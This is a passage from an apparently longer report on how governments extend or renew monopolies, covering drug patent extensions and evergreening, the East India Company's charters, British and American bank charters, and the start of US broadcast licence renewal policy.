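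The ruling left Congress free to extend copyright again, but there was no strong push for another extension and Congress did not pass one. Works from 1923 entered the public domain at the start of 2019, and *Steamboat Willie* followed on 1 January 2024. Several changes contributed, though it is unclear which mattered most. American law had caught up with Europe's, so supporters of extension had lost one of their best arguments. Internet companies, libraries and many ordinary users had begun to oppose stronger copyright, and in 2012 they defeated a major bill against online piracy. Disney also had less to lose because it kept its trademarks and the copyrights in later versions of Mickey Mouse.

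### Time restored for drug trials

Drug companies can lengthen their protection without a new law. One way is a standard procedure in the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which compensates them for part of the time a drug spends in testing and review. A company can recover half the time it spent on clinical trials after the patent was granted, plus all the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review the application. The Act sets several limits:

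- The extension cannot exceed five years.
- The patent cannot last more than fourteen years after the FDA approves the drug.
- The company can extend only one patent per drug, and only once.

Suppose trials take six years and the review takes eighteen months. The company can then claim four and a half more years of patent term. But if the patent has eleven years left at approval, the fourteen-year limit reduces the extension to three years.

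This procedure relies on dates that the FDA has in its own records, so there is less to argue about than in the old remuneration hearings, which depended on what the holder had earned.

But the limits apply only to the patent that the company chooses to extend, so other patents on the same drug can last longer. Feldman (2023) finds that drugs have long monopolies on average whether or not their makers used the Hatch-Waxman extension, and describes the extension as only the first of many moves to gain more time.

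### Later patents on the same drug

The first patent on a drug usually covers its active ingredient. Later patents, often called secondary patents, may cover a coating, a dose, a manufacturing method or the treatment of another disease. When a company uses these patents to extend its exclusive rights beyond the first patent's term, critics call it evergreening.

*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines* (2022) cites a 2012 study by Amy Kapczynski and colleagues, which estimated that patents on formulations could add an average of 6.5 years of protection and patents on methods of use 7.4 years. The review also describes a study of two HIV drugs with 108 patents between them, which together could have delayed generic competition until at least 2028, twelve years after the patents on the basic compounds expired.

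In a 2018 study, Robin Feldman tracked each patent or other exclusive right that companies added between 2005 and 2015 to the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs and the patents that their makers say protect them. Of the new entries, 78% were for drugs already on the market. Among roughly 100 best-selling drugs, more than 70% had their protection extended at least once.

Existing drugs should make up much of the list, because a drug is new only once but can gain patents for many years afterward, so the 78% figure is not very surprising. The figure for best-sellers is more informative, because it suggests that companies add protection to the drugs for which it is worth the most.

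An added patent does not always delay a competitor. The University of Akron's *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited* (2024) criticizes studies that rely on nominal patent life, which runs until the last patent on a drug expires. A generic company may defeat that patent in court or design a version that does not infringe it, so the date when a generic goes on sale is a better measure.

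### Humira

Competing versions of AbbVie's Humira, an injected antibody for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases, faced an unusually long delay. The FDA approved Humira on 31 December 2002, and the main American patent expired at the end of 2016. By then the FDA had approved a competing version from Amgen.

After its original patent on the drug Humira, AbbVie obtained more than a hundred further patents on formulations, manufacturing methods and uses, some of which would last into the 2030s. Amgen had developed a competing version but did not start selling it in the United States. In 2017 the two companies settled their dispute, and Amgen agreed to wait until 31 January 2023. Other manufacturers accepted later dates in 2023. In Europe, where AbbVie had fewer such patents, competitors entered the market in October 2018.

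American patients and insurers waited about six years after Humira's main patent expired for competing versions of the drug, which reached Europeans more than four years earlier. AbbVie's sales of Humira in the United States exceeded $18 billion in 2022.

Many patents together can protect a drug even if each one is weak. If a challenger has a 90% chance of defeating any one patent, and the cases are independent, the chance of defeating all ten patents in a group is about 35%, and the chance of defeating all fifty in a larger group is about 0.5%. Real cases are not independent, since one weakness can bring down several related patents, but the cost of fighting them all is a good reason to settle. Buyers of Humira sued AbbVie under competition law, and a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2022, partly because patent law does not limit how many patents one company may hold.

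Humira is an extreme case. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (2025) found that generic versions of Gleevec, Copaxone, Celebrex and Lumigan arrived seven to thirteen months after the key patents and related protection expired. Even a short delay can be valuable. Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug with the longest delay of the four, had sales of $3.1 billion in the year before its first generic competitor arrived.

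Companies can also move patients to a new version before the old one loses protection. In September 2025 the FDA approved a form of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda that a nurse can inject under the skin in minutes, instead of infusing it slowly into a vein. The main American patents on the original expire in 2028. If most patients have switched by then, a cheaper copy of the original will have fewer customers. *The impact of an ‘evergreening’ strategy nearing patent expiration* (2024) studies a similar second version of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab in the Netherlands.

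### Do later patents pay for real improvements?

Drug companies reply that new versions help patients, for instance by making a medicine easier to take as prescribed, and that nobody would develop them without protection. *Impact of evergreening on patients and health insurance* sets out this defence, which is clearly right in some cases. For example, an injection that takes minutes instead of half an hour saves time for patients and hospitals.

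It is harder to establish whether the usual new version is worth its price. *Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs* followed 206 drugs that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2010 but did not assess how much the new formulations helped. It does note that generic manufacturers may turn to the new formulation and neglect the old one.

Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, tested whether longer monopolies lead to more drug research. Multiple patents on one drug substantially delayed generic competition, and drugs that were more novel got longer extensions, which is roughly how a reward should work. But the longer monopolies led to very little additional drug development. This seriously weakens the industry's argument, which depends on the extra years producing such development.

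The industry also disputes that there is much delay. Mossoff, in *Drug Patents Do Not Cause High Drug Prices*, argues that widely quoted patent counts are unreliable and that data on generic prescriptions contradict them. IPWatchdog's *Policymakers Are Falling for a Drug-Pricing Myth* (2026) notes that generics typically appear 12 to 14 years after a drug's approval, a period that has been stable for decades, and that generics now fill nine in ten American prescriptions.

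These figures show that most drug monopolies end and that the typical one is not getting longer. They do not rule out an effect from later patents, because a stable monopoly length may already include the delay those patents cause. An average also obscures the longer monopolies on the most expensive drugs. The four in the 2025 study had between 14 and 18 years without generic competition, and Humira had 20. Counting prescriptions gives a cheap antibiotic as much weight as a cancer drug that costs thousands of times more.

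Landslide (2025), a magazine for intellectual property lawyers, cites the cholesterol drug Lipitor as an example of the system working. Generics entered in 2011, after the patents on the compound and on its enantiomer (one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule) had expired, and the price fell quickly. But critics consider enantiomer patents a form of evergreening, so even Lipitor's protection may have been extended.

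A patent on a real improvement does not have to delay copies of the original. If a company patents a once-a-day tablet and anyone may sell the old twice-a-day version, patients and insurers can decide whether the convenience is worth the price. The case against later patents is strongest when those patents also keep the old version off the market.

### Conditional exclusivity in Europe

The European Union attaches conditions to some of the extra time. Separately from patents, EU law bars competitors from relying on a new medicine's trial results for eight years, and keeps generics off the market for two more years. An important new use can add another year.

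In 2023 the European Commission proposed to shorten the guaranteed period of protection for new medicines from ten years to eight. Companies could regain time by, for example, supplying the medicine in every member state (two years) or meeting an unmet medical need (six months). Drug companies objected that launching in every country depended partly on national authorities, whose price negotiations can be slow.

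Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a milder version in December 2025. It guarantees eight years of data protection and one year of protection from generic sales. A company can extend this nine-year total to as many as eleven years by meeting conditions such as addressing an unmet need or proving that a new use brings a significant clinical benefit.

Inventors who had earned too little got more time through the nineteenth-century hearings. In Europe, companies get more time for a benefit to patients, and the rules set the conditions and an eleven-year maximum in advance. That maximum does not apply to patents, so a company with enough later patents may still keep competitors out for longer.

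## The East India Company's charters, 1600 to 1833

The English East India Company paid customs duties, lent the government money and eventually ruled much of India, so decisions about its exclusive right also affected public finance and defence. By contrast, a government usually loses nothing by refusing to extend a patent.

The Company had exclusive rights to a trade rather than a technology. No other English subject could legally trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that included most of Asia. The monopoly began as a renewable fifteen-year term, then became perpetual with a condition trigger, and finally came under dated terms set by Parliament.

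### The charter of 1600

Queen Elizabeth I granted the first charter on 31 December 1600 for a term of fifteen years. If the trade proved profitable to the realm, the Company could petition for fifteen more. If it proved unprofitable to the Crown or the realm, the monarch could void the charter on two years' notice. Two years was short notice for this trade, since the commander of the Company's first fleet was away for almost twenty-nine months.

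Elizabeth also promised to license no one else without the Company's consent. Her successor, James I, broke that promise in 1604. He let Sir Edward Michelborne, a courtier whom the Company had expelled, trade in Asia "notwithstanding any grant or charter to the contrary". According to *The "Separate Voyages" of the Company*, the licence covered only places where the Company had not established itself, but Michelborne spent eighteen months on piracy and attacked the Dutch, who were much stronger in the region than the English.

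### The condition in the 1609 charter

James gave the Company a new charter in 1609. It made the monopoly perpetual, but the king or his heirs could end it if they judged that it was not profitable to the Crown or the realm. The notice period for ending it rose to three years.

The charter did not define "profitable". Critics counted against the trade the silver that the Company shipped abroad, the oaks it cut down for ships and the sailors who died on its voyages. In a 1628 petition to Parliament, the Company pointed to re-exports. It had imported £208,000 worth of pepper in 1627, of which £180,000 went on to other countries. The Company asked Parliament to suppress the trade if it was unprofitable and otherwise to support it publicly, but got no answer.

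*The Company and the King* points out that this left the king as the only judge, and he had interests of his own. In 1617 James, who was also king of Scotland, chartered a rival Scottish East India Company. He used the Scottish seal, which let him respect the wording of the English charter. The English company and another trading company had to buy out the Scottish licence.

*The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) describes a 1628 scheme that would have given Charles I a fifth of the Company's stock and profits in return for royal protection. The Company refused. In 1635 Charles licensed a competing syndicate led by the merchant William Courten. He later received credit for £10,000 of the syndicate's stock, which gave him a stake in a competitor while he still judged whether the Company deserved its monopoly.

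Charles justified the licence by accusing the Company of neglecting the nation's interests and breaking the conditions of its grant. He could have given the three years' notice on those grounds, but he never did. He assured the Company that Courten's ships would stay out of its territory, but in 1637 he authorized the syndicate to trade in the East for five years regardless of the Company's objections. Courten's ships plundered an Indian vessel in the Red Sea, and the authorities in the Indian port of Surat imprisoned the Company's staff for it.

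The condition therefore did little for the Company, which never received the warning it was entitled to. It also did little for the Crown or the public, because nobody formally tested whether the monopoly should continue, even though the Company was £300,000 in debt by 1629 and some members would later have been glad of three years to bring home their ships and property. Presumably the king saw little to gain from a test. Giving notice would have put the Company's customs duties at risk, while licensing a rival brought in money and the Company kept paying its duties.

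In February 1693 the House of Commons tried to use the notice clause, resolving to ask William III to dissolve the Company on three years' warning. William instead gave the Company a new charter that October. According to *The Government of India*, the charters of 1693 and 1694 could again be revoked on three years' warning.

### Payments and forced loans

Because the monarch could undermine the monopoly at any time, the Company kept paying to protect it. In the early 1620s it gave £20,000 to James I and the Duke of Buckingham, the royal favourite, as a share of what it had captured from Portuguese ships. Charles I raised the duty on pepper by 70% in 1636.

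In 1641, short of money and in conflict with Parliament, Charles took the Company's whole stock of pepper on credit, promising to pay in four instalments. He then resold it for cash at a loss. Bogart values the pepper at £63,283, while *The Company and the King* dates the sale to 1640 and puts it at £65,000. The Company had recovered about £21,000 by the late 1640s and got another £10,500 in the 1660s, so it lost roughly half of what it was owed.

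The Company's loans to one government did not secure its charter under the next. It lent the republican government £50,000 in 1655 and £15,000 in 1659, and obtained a new charter from Oliver Cromwell in between. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the new government cancelled the charter and both loans. The Company then gave Charles II silver plate worth £3,000 and his brother £1,000 in cash, and received a royal charter soon afterward. It lent Charles II £120,000 in 1666 and 1667 and a further £150,000 in the 1670s. In the early 1680s, after rivals had raised £1 million for a competing company, the East India Company gave him 10,000 guineas and promised a similar present every New Year's Day.

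### Parliament's dated terms

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown, the Commons resolved that only an act of Parliament could stop English subjects from trading in the East Indies. A few years later, William III needed money for a war with France. The Company offered to lend him £500,000 at 4% interest. A later account, *Monarchs, institutional change, and the trade of the English East India Company* (Bogart and Del Angel, 2019), puts the offer at £700,000. A rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8% in exchange for the monopoly, and Parliament accepted in 1698. The old company had until September 1701 to stop trading, but it arranged a merger with the new one.

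The table lists the parliamentary grants that followed. A dash means that Bogart reports no payment.

| Year | Term granted | Price paid | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1698 | To at least 1711 | £2 million loan at 8% | Monopoly passes to a new company |
| 1709 | At least 18 years | £1.2 million loan without interest | Old and new companies merge |
| 1712 | To at least 1733 | — | None |
| 1730 | To at least 1769 | £200,000, and lower interest on the government's debt | None |
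| 1744 | To at least 1780 | £1 million loan at 3% | None |
| 1781 | To at least 1791 | £400,000 (partly unpaid), and three quarters of dividends above 8% | None |
| 1793 | To at least 1813 | £500,000 a year toward old debts, after a 10% dividend (largely unpaid) | At least 3,000 tons of shipping a year for British manufactured exports |
| 1813 | To 1833, China only | — | Trade with India opens |
| 1833 | None for trade | — | Trade with China opens |

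Under the 1709 terms, the monopoly lasted at least eighteen years, then continued by default until the government gave three years' notice and repaid the £3.2 million it owed the Company. A new loan increased the amount the government had to repay to end the monopoly. In 1730 that amount was about half of the government's annual revenue.

A challenger could offer to make the payment. In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool proposed to raise the £3.2 million in five instalments. Their new company would control the trade as a whole but license individual traders for a fee. The Commons rejected the plan by 223 votes to 138, and the Company bought thirty-six more guaranteed years in the same session.

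Bogart finds that after 1744 Parliament reopened the Company's trading rights only when a guaranteed term ran out. Before then it had not waited for terms to end. The 1744 extension, for example, came twenty-five years early because the government wanted money for a war. Bogart attributes the change to calmer politics and better public borrowing. Once investors readily bought perpetual government bonds, ministers had less need for emergency loans from the Company.

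This greater security applied to the right to trade, but the government could still demand money during a term. After the Company gained control of Bengal's taxes in 1765, the government required it to pay £400,000 a year from 1767, although the guaranteed term had more than a decade left.

Shipowners seem to have noticed the change in the Company's legal position. They leased specially built vessels to the Company, and leaving the trade early was costly. Bogart and Del Angel compared ships that returned to England within a year of a change of monarch with ships that returned at other times. Before 1700, ships that returned near a change of monarch were significantly more likely to leave the trade for good. After 1700, a new monarch had little effect on whether ships left, although owners delayed their next voyage. Other things also changed around 1700, so the comparison cannot isolate the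 effect of Parliament's charters, but it fits the view that royal discretion had been a serious risk.

### Renewal in 1781 and 1793

Lord North's government first asked for a £2 million loan in exchange for renewing the East India Company's charter in 1781. It lowered the demand to £1.4 million and, when the Company still refused, threatened to end the charter. It settled for £400,000 and a share of the larger dividends, but did not receive all of the £400,000.

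The Company had a strong position because the government relied on it to pay for the army that defended India against France. By the 1780s it also had more than sixty supporters in the House of Commons. When Charles James Fox proposed a bill in 1783 to increase government control over the Company, its directors and shareholders joined the king to defeat the bill in the House of Lords, which helped bring down the government.

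By the next renewal, Manchester's cotton manufacturers wanted cheaper shipping to India, and Liverpool's merchants wanted the exports to leave from their port. Henry Dundas, who negotiated for the government, was open to free trade in exports but wanted the Company to keep its monopoly on imports, which he considered the best way of bringing India's surplus revenue to England. War with France also looked likely. The renewal extended the Company's charter by twenty years and guaranteed the manufacturers 3,000 tons of cargo space a year, a small share of the trade.

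### India in 1813, China in 1833

When this term ended, the government opened the trade with India but kept the China monopoly. Bogart gives several reasons.

The northern manufacturers had become more important to the economy and better organized, and opponents of the monopoly sent Parliament 130 petitions in 1813. Some ministers had also come to favor free trade. Lord Melville, who helped regulate the Company, argued that an efficient Company would compete successfully with private traders because of its capital and experience, and that a monopoly for an inefficient one was unjust to both Britain and India.

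The Company also lost influence at a bad time. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and an election followed in October. The Company still had 87 members of Parliament on its side, down from 89 in April, but the share of them who supported the government had fallen from 57% to 28%. Its shares fell by 6.4% relative to the Bank of England's between the end of May 1812 and the end of March 1813. The assassination was probably not decisive, since the manufacturers' campaign and the new thinking about trade did not depend on it. The fall in the share price was also modest, perhaps because investors already expected the change or thought the China trade mattered more.

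Customs revenue helps to explain why Parliament treated the two markets differently. Tea came from China, while most of the other goods on which the Company paid duty came from India:

| Company customs | 1799 | 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | £580,000 | £2,975,000 |
| Other goods | £864,000 | £135,000 |
| Other goods as a share of all government revenue | 2.9% | 0.2% |

The government could therefore open the Indian trade with little risk to its revenue. Bogart suggests that the government still valued having a monopolist to tax in the thriving China trade. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it, because private importers could also have paid duty on tea.

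Ending the monopoly one market at a time made the decision easier for the government, which could meet many of the demands from Liverpool and Manchester without risking nearly £3 million a year in tea duties. The Company also kept its most lucrative trade.

The China monopoly was due to expire in 1833 unless Parliament renewed it. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington's government signaled an interest in ending it, but that government had strong connections to the Company, and the outcome was uncertain. Lord Grey's government, formed after George IV died in June 1830, had weaker ties to the Company and was more critical of the monopoly. It ended both the monopoly and the Company's trading business.

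*The East India Company 1784-1834* (1940) describes how the Company became the dominant power in India over the half-century in which it gradually lost its trading privileges. The 1833 act let it continue governing there until 1854, and the Crown took over only in 1858, after a major rebellion.

### The date and the opposition

An expiry date was not enough to end the monopoly. The Company kept its position when its guaranteed terms ran out in 1780 and 1791, because its opponents were weaker than its supporters and the government needed it for defence. In 1698, opponents had taken the monopoly from the old company without relying on an expiry date, by outbidding it when the government was desperate for money. They wanted the monopoly for themselves, unlike the manufacturers of 1813, who wanted to trade without a monopoly.

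The Company needed a new act for each guaranteed term, so the expiry dates forced ministers to negotiate and Parliament to debate the act's provisions. Manufacturers and merchants also knew when to organize, and they campaigned harder in 1813 than they had two decades earlier. Between renewals, the dates protected the Company, since opponents who gained strength in the middle of a term usually had to wait until it ended.

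The timing was also partly luck. By August 1818, 66% of the Company's members of Parliament supported the government, more than twice the share in 1813. If the term had ended five years later, the Company would have had more allies in power but would still have faced the same manufacturers.

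## Bank charters in Britain and the United States

The Bank of England held its privileges on much the same terms as the East India Company did after 1709, with a guaranteed minimum term and continuation by default. The First and Second Banks of the United States did similar work, but their twenty-year charters would end unless renewed. Both charters expired because no renewal became law.

### The Bank of England's nine renewals

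Parliament founded the Bank of England in 1694 to help pay for a war with France. In *Paying for Privilege*, Broz and Grossman (2003) describe how a group of investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8% interest and in return became a corporation with the right to run a banking business. The charter guaranteed the Bank eleven years. From August 1705, the government could repay the loan and dissolve the Bank on a year's notice. Until it did, the Bank carried on and collected its interest.

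The Bank of England's first charter did not keep out competitors. In 1695 Parliament chartered a rival, the Land Bank, which never opened because its promoters could not raise enough money to lend to the government. The Bank of England used its next two charter renewals to get an exclusive right. In 1697 Parliament promised to establish no other bank, and in 1708 it barred any group of more than six people from running a bank in England.

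The table follows Broz and Grossman's list of charters, except for the 1844 payment, which comes from *The Bank of England's profits across 300 years* (Anson and Capie, 2022).

| Year | Guaranteed until | Years left on old guarantee | What the government got | Main change in privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1694 | 1705 | — | £1.2 million loan at 8% | Right to run a bank |
| 1697 | 1710 | 8 | £1 million in new capital, mostly subscribed in existing government debt | No other bank by act of Parliament |
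| 1708 | 1732 | 1–2 | £400,000 loan without interest | No other bank with more than six partners |
| 1713 | 1742 | 19 | Help in circulating £1.2 million of short-term debt | None |
| 1742 | 1764 | 0 | £1.6 million loan without interest | None |
| 1764 | 1786 | 0 | £110,000 fee, and £1 million loan at 3% for two years | None |
| 1781 | 1812 | 5 | £2 million loan at 3% for three years | None |
| 1800 | 1833 | 12 | £3 million loan without interest for six years | None |
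| 1833 | 1855 | 0 | — | Large rivals may take deposits in London |
| 1844 | 1855 | 11 | £180,000 a year | Monopoly of note issue confirmed |

The 1844 act reorganized the Bank without changing the expiry date of its guarantee. Four of the eight renewals that did extend the guarantee came at least five years before the existing one expired.

Broz and Grossman argue that the government and the Bank both wanted a contract they could reopen. The government could not predict its wars or how profitable the monopoly would become, and the Bank could not predict its competitors. Ministers could use the power to dissolve the Bank as a bargaining tool, but exercising it would have meant repaying the whole debt, doing without a major lender and persuading investors to trust a successor. In 1833 the government repaid £3.7 million, a quarter of what it owed the Bank, so dissolving the Bank that year would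 have meant repaying nearly £15 million.

Ministers also did not know how profitable the charter was. Anson and Capie note that the Bank kept its accounts secret, first publishing them in 1971, and find little evidence that anyone negotiated a renewal knowing its actual profits. The interest-free loan of 1742 cost the Bank about £80,000 a year in lost interest, when its annual profits were around £500,000. In 1764 the Bank paid £110,000, about a quarter of that year's profits, for twenty-two more guaranteed years.

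### Deficits and the timing of renewal

Broz and Grossman used a duration model, a statistical method for studying how long something lasts, to find out why Parliament replaced a charter in one year and not another. The hazard in this model is the chance that Parliament replaces the current charter in a particular year, given that the charter has survived until then. Broz and Grossman estimated how the hazard changes with the state of the government's budget.

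The data cover nine charters over 151 years, so the average hazard is about 6% a year. The median charter lasted seventeen years before a new one replaced it.

Broz and Grossman measure the budget surplus as a percentage of revenue and spending combined. Each additional percentage point of surplus multiplies the hazard by 0.934, so a larger deficit makes renewal more likely. Britain was at war in 70 of the 151 years. The average deficit was 16.8% in those years and 6.6% over the whole period, a difference of 10.2 points. The hazard in a typical war year, relative to an average year, is therefore

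0.934^(−10.2) ≈ 2.0

Broz and Grossman describe this as an increase of 50%, but their figure of 0.497 is the hazard in an average year divided by the hazard in a war year, so renewal was roughly twice as likely in a war year as in an average one. Their averages imply a surplus of about 2.3% in years of peace, which would make renewal 3.7 times as likely in a war year as in a peaceful one.

Nine renewals is a small sample for this estimate. Six fell in war years, but there would be about a one in five chance of at least six doing so if renewals were timed at random. The model uses the size of each year's deficit, which gives it more information than this count, and the result holds for three different measures of the budget. The model does not predict the 1833 renewal well. Broz and Grossman suggest that by then the bond market had made the government less dependent on the Bank's loans.

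They also found that a 1% rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year increased the hazard by about 13%. They take this as a sign that ministers came back for a larger share when the monopoly looked more profitable. But the price might also have risen because investors expected a renewal and bought shares in advance, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish with annual data.

The model explains only when Parliament renewed the Bank's charter. Parliament never dissolved the Bank, so the data cannot show what might have led it to do so.

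### The 1781 debate

In June 1781, during the American war, the prime minister, Lord North, proposed to extend the Bank's privileges from 1786 to 1812 in return for a £2 million loan at 3%. North wanted the money to pay off navy debt, which was expensive and damaging the government's credit. He estimated that the public would gain between £300,000 and £500,000.

George Savile, a member for Yorkshire, objected to the price. "The public had an estate to sell," he told the Commons, and the question was what it was worth. He calculated that the government was selling several million pounds' worth of monopoly profits for £150,000. The £150,000 is what the government would save on the three-year loan if it otherwise had to pay 5.5% interest.

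North and the Bank's governor, William Ewer, replied that some of the Bank's profits came from its reputation, its large capital and the work of its directors rather than from the monopoly. Some members pointed out that this was partly circular, because the Bank owed much of its reputation and size to the charter.

Savile also thought the timing was wrong. The charter had five years to run, and the government could expect better terms once the war was over. The Bank would have continued after 1786 without a new act, so waiting would not have endangered it. But North needed the money immediately, and the Commons passed the bill by 109 votes to 30. The Bank got twenty-six more years in which no government could give it notice, in return for a loan that lasted three years.

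### The First Bank of the United States

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, based his plan for a national bank on the Bank of England's charter, according to Hill's *The First Bank of the United States*. Thomas Jefferson thought the Constitution gave Congress no power to create one. Econlib's *Bank Controversies* records that the bank bill passed the House by 39 votes to 20 in February 1791.

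The First Bank's privileges were narrower than the Bank of England's. It was the only bank that had branches across the country and held the federal government's deposits, but it competed with banks chartered by the states. It could discipline state banks by collecting their notes and demanding gold or silver in exchange.

Shareholders of the First Bank of the United States asked Congress to renew its charter in 1808, three years before it expired, and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin recommended renewal in March 1809. Congress took no action that year, and in 1810 the House gave the request only a quick reading. Under the British default, a charter continued until Parliament acted to end it, so the same delay would have kept the Bank in business.

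Congress finally debated the renewal in January 1811. Hamilton was dead and his party was out of power. State banks had become much more numerous, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that they lobbied against the First Bank because they resented its control over them. Virginia's legislature instructed its senators to oppose the renewal as unconstitutional. The House rejected the renewal by one vote. In February the Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank.

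Few arrangements had been made for the expiry of the Bank's charter. Gallatin explained in the Treasury Department's *Bank of the United States*, a report sent to the House six weeks before the deadline, that the 1791 act had no expiry clause as such but made the subscribers a corporation until 4 March 1811. He presumed that the government or the Bank would find a way to collect debts after that day. The Bank then owed $13.7 million, payable on demand, and private borrowers owed it $14.6 million. It was also unclear whether the government would still have to accept the Bank's notes as payment.

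When Congress declared war on Britain the following year, the government had lost its main source of loans. By 1815 it was deep in debt, and many state banks had stopped exchanging their notes for gold or silver. Several bills for a new national bank failed before one succeeded in April 1816 (Hill, *The Second Bank of the United States*). The Second Bank also got a twenty-year charter, and it had more than three times the capital of the first.

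### Jackson's veto

The Second Bank applied for renewal in January 1832, four years early. President Andrew Jackson distrusted banks. According to the Bill of Rights Institute, the Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, knew that he had enough votes in Congress to renew the charter but not to override a veto. He gambled that Jackson would not dare to veto the renewal of a popular institution while running for re-election.

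*National bank veto* records that the House passed the bill by 107 votes to 85 and that the Senate also approved it. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July. In his message to the Senate, *Veto of the Second Bank*, he complained about the price, much as Savile had in 1781. The Bank's stock had a face value of $28 million, and Jackson estimated that with a new charter it would sell for $42 million, even after buyers allowed for the $3 million that the Bank would pay the government. He concluded that the monopoly was worth $17 million and that Congress was selling it for $3 million without inviting other bids, although another group of citizens had offered better terms.

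Supporters of the Bank warned that closing it would hurt borrowers, because it would have to call in its loans. Jackson replied, "But will there ever be a time when this reason will be less powerful?" If the disruption justified renewing the charter in 1832, it would justify every later renewal, and the Bank would be permanent.

Jackson also called the renewal premature. Henry Clay, his opponent in the election, replied in his *Speech on Jackson's Bank Veto* that Jackson had raised the subject in 1829 and had said it could not be settled too soon.

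The Senate then voted 22 to 19 to override the veto, short of the 28 votes needed, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Jackson won the election and had most of the government's deposits moved to state banks by the end of 1833. Biddle responded by cutting credit and calling in loans, hoping that the public would blame Jackson, but this strengthened Jackson's argument that the Bank served the wealthy. In April 1834 the House voted against a new charter.

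The Bank survived for a few years without its federal privileges. CHISE's *Bank War* describes how Biddle obtained a state charter from Pennsylvania weeks before the federal one expired in March 1836. The Bank went into liquidation in 1841. The country had several more banking crises before Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913.

### Why the outcomes differed

Whether a charter ended or continued by default made the clearest difference in 1832. Majorities in both houses wanted to keep the Second Bank, and under the British rule Jackson would have had to persuade Congress to pass an act dissolving it. He could still have removed the government's deposits, as he did without new legislation, so the Bank might have kept its charter but lost much of its influence.

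The effect in 1811 is less certain. If everyone who voted against renewal had also voted for dissolution, a bill to dissolve the First Bank would have passed both houses by the same narrow margins. It would then have gone to President James Madison, who favored renewal, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A veto would probably have saved the Bank. Some members who were prepared to let the charter run out might also have been unwilling to close a working bank.

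In Britain, the default made little visible difference for 150 years, because Parliament passed a renewal each time, as it presumably would have done if the charter had been about to lapse. Some politicians even spoke as though the charter would lapse. Sir Henry Parnell told the Commons in December 1830 that it would "expire in 1833", according to Hansard. The default became important only after 1844. The last guarantee ran out in 1855, and the Bank continued without another renewal, remaining in private hands until the government nationalized it in 1946.

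An American renewal needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or two thirds of both houses, while a British one needed the Commons, the Lords and the Crown. The number of bodies that could block a bill therefore does not explain much by itself. A British minister who negotiated with the Bank could usually count on a majority in the Commons, whereas President Jackson was elected separately from Congress and complained that it had not consulted the executive about the bill. Independent bodies make deadlock more likely, but whether deadlock hurts or helps the charter holder depends on what happens by default if no bill passes.

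The effect of a government's need for money is easier to see in the United States, where the need changed while the rules stayed the same. Madison had opposed the First Bank in 1791. He reluctantly accepted the case for a new bank in April 1814, to finance the war, then withdrew his support later that year as peace talks progressed. He returned to the idea when the government's finances worsened, and signed the 1816 act. By 1832 the need had largely gone. Davies (2008) writes in *The “Monster” of Chestnut Street* that the Second Bank had virtually erased the war debt. This made it easier for Jackson to do without the Bank, but it cannot fully explain why the charter was not renewed, since Congress still voted to keep the Bank.

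The American banks also had stronger competitors. State banks had their own charters and friends in state legislatures, and they stood to gain federal deposits if the national bank closed. In England, the six-partner limit kept every other bank small, which probably weakened any campaign against the monopoly. Parliament began to relax the rule after a banking crisis in 1825, which many people blamed partly on the weakness of small country banks.

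## Renewal of broadcast licences and utility franchises

Regulators renew thousands of broadcast licences and cable franchises, and very few holders lose theirs to a rival. The British and American bank charters, by contrast, came up for renewal about once in a generation, and each renewal was a political event.

Lawyers call an incumbent licensee's advantage at renewal "renewal expectancy". Some of it comes from rules that favor the incumbent. The rest arises because the incumbent, unlike a challenger with only a plan, already has equipment, staff who know how to run it and a record that the regulator can examine.

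### Comparative hearings and the WHDH decision

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American radio and television stations. Each licence covers one frequency in one area, so the holder still competes with other stations. Until 1981 a licence lasted at most three years. Congress then allowed five years for television and seven for radio, and in 1996 it set a maximum of eight years for both.

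In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that when two applicants want the same frequency, the FCC must hear both before granting either application. The same reasoning let anyone apply for a station whose licence was about to expire, though the case itself did not concern a renewal. When someone did apply, the FCC held a comparative hearing between the incumbent and the challenger.

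In hearings for new stations, the FCC favored applicants who owned no other media (diversification) and who would run the station themselves (integration). A group of local investors could do well on both counts against an incumbent that owned several stations and a newspaper. The incumbent's main advantage was its record, so the result depended on how much weight the FCC gave it.

In January 1969 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WHDH-TV in Boston, whose owner also published the *Herald Traveler*, and gave the channel to a local group. WHDH's history was unusual because the head of its parent company had lunched privately with the FCC's chairman while the original application was pending in the 1950s. The FCC had later reopened the case and given the station only a four-month licence.

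Other broadcasters were alarmed anyway, since many of them also owned newspapers or other stations. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill, S. 2004, under which the FCC could consider rival applicants only after finding that renewal would not be in the public interest. Citizen groups called this "back-door racism" because it would protect the existing owners, few of whom were members of minorities. Their opposition slowed the bill, as Judge J. Skelly Wright later recounted.

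The FCC then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970) limited the hearing to whether the incumbent had provided "substantial" service. If it had, the FCC would renew the licence without comparing the incumbent with the challenger. The *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal* summarizes a report that accused the FCC of adopting a policy that would grant licences in perpetuity. It also records that in February 1971, thirteen months after adopting the test, the FCC opened an inquiry into what "substantial service" meant for television.

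### The courts and the 1996 Act

In June 1971, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the commission's renewal policy in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission*. Judge Wright held that a challenger was entitled to a full comparative hearing, but his opinion also said that an incumbent's superior record should count heavily in its favor.

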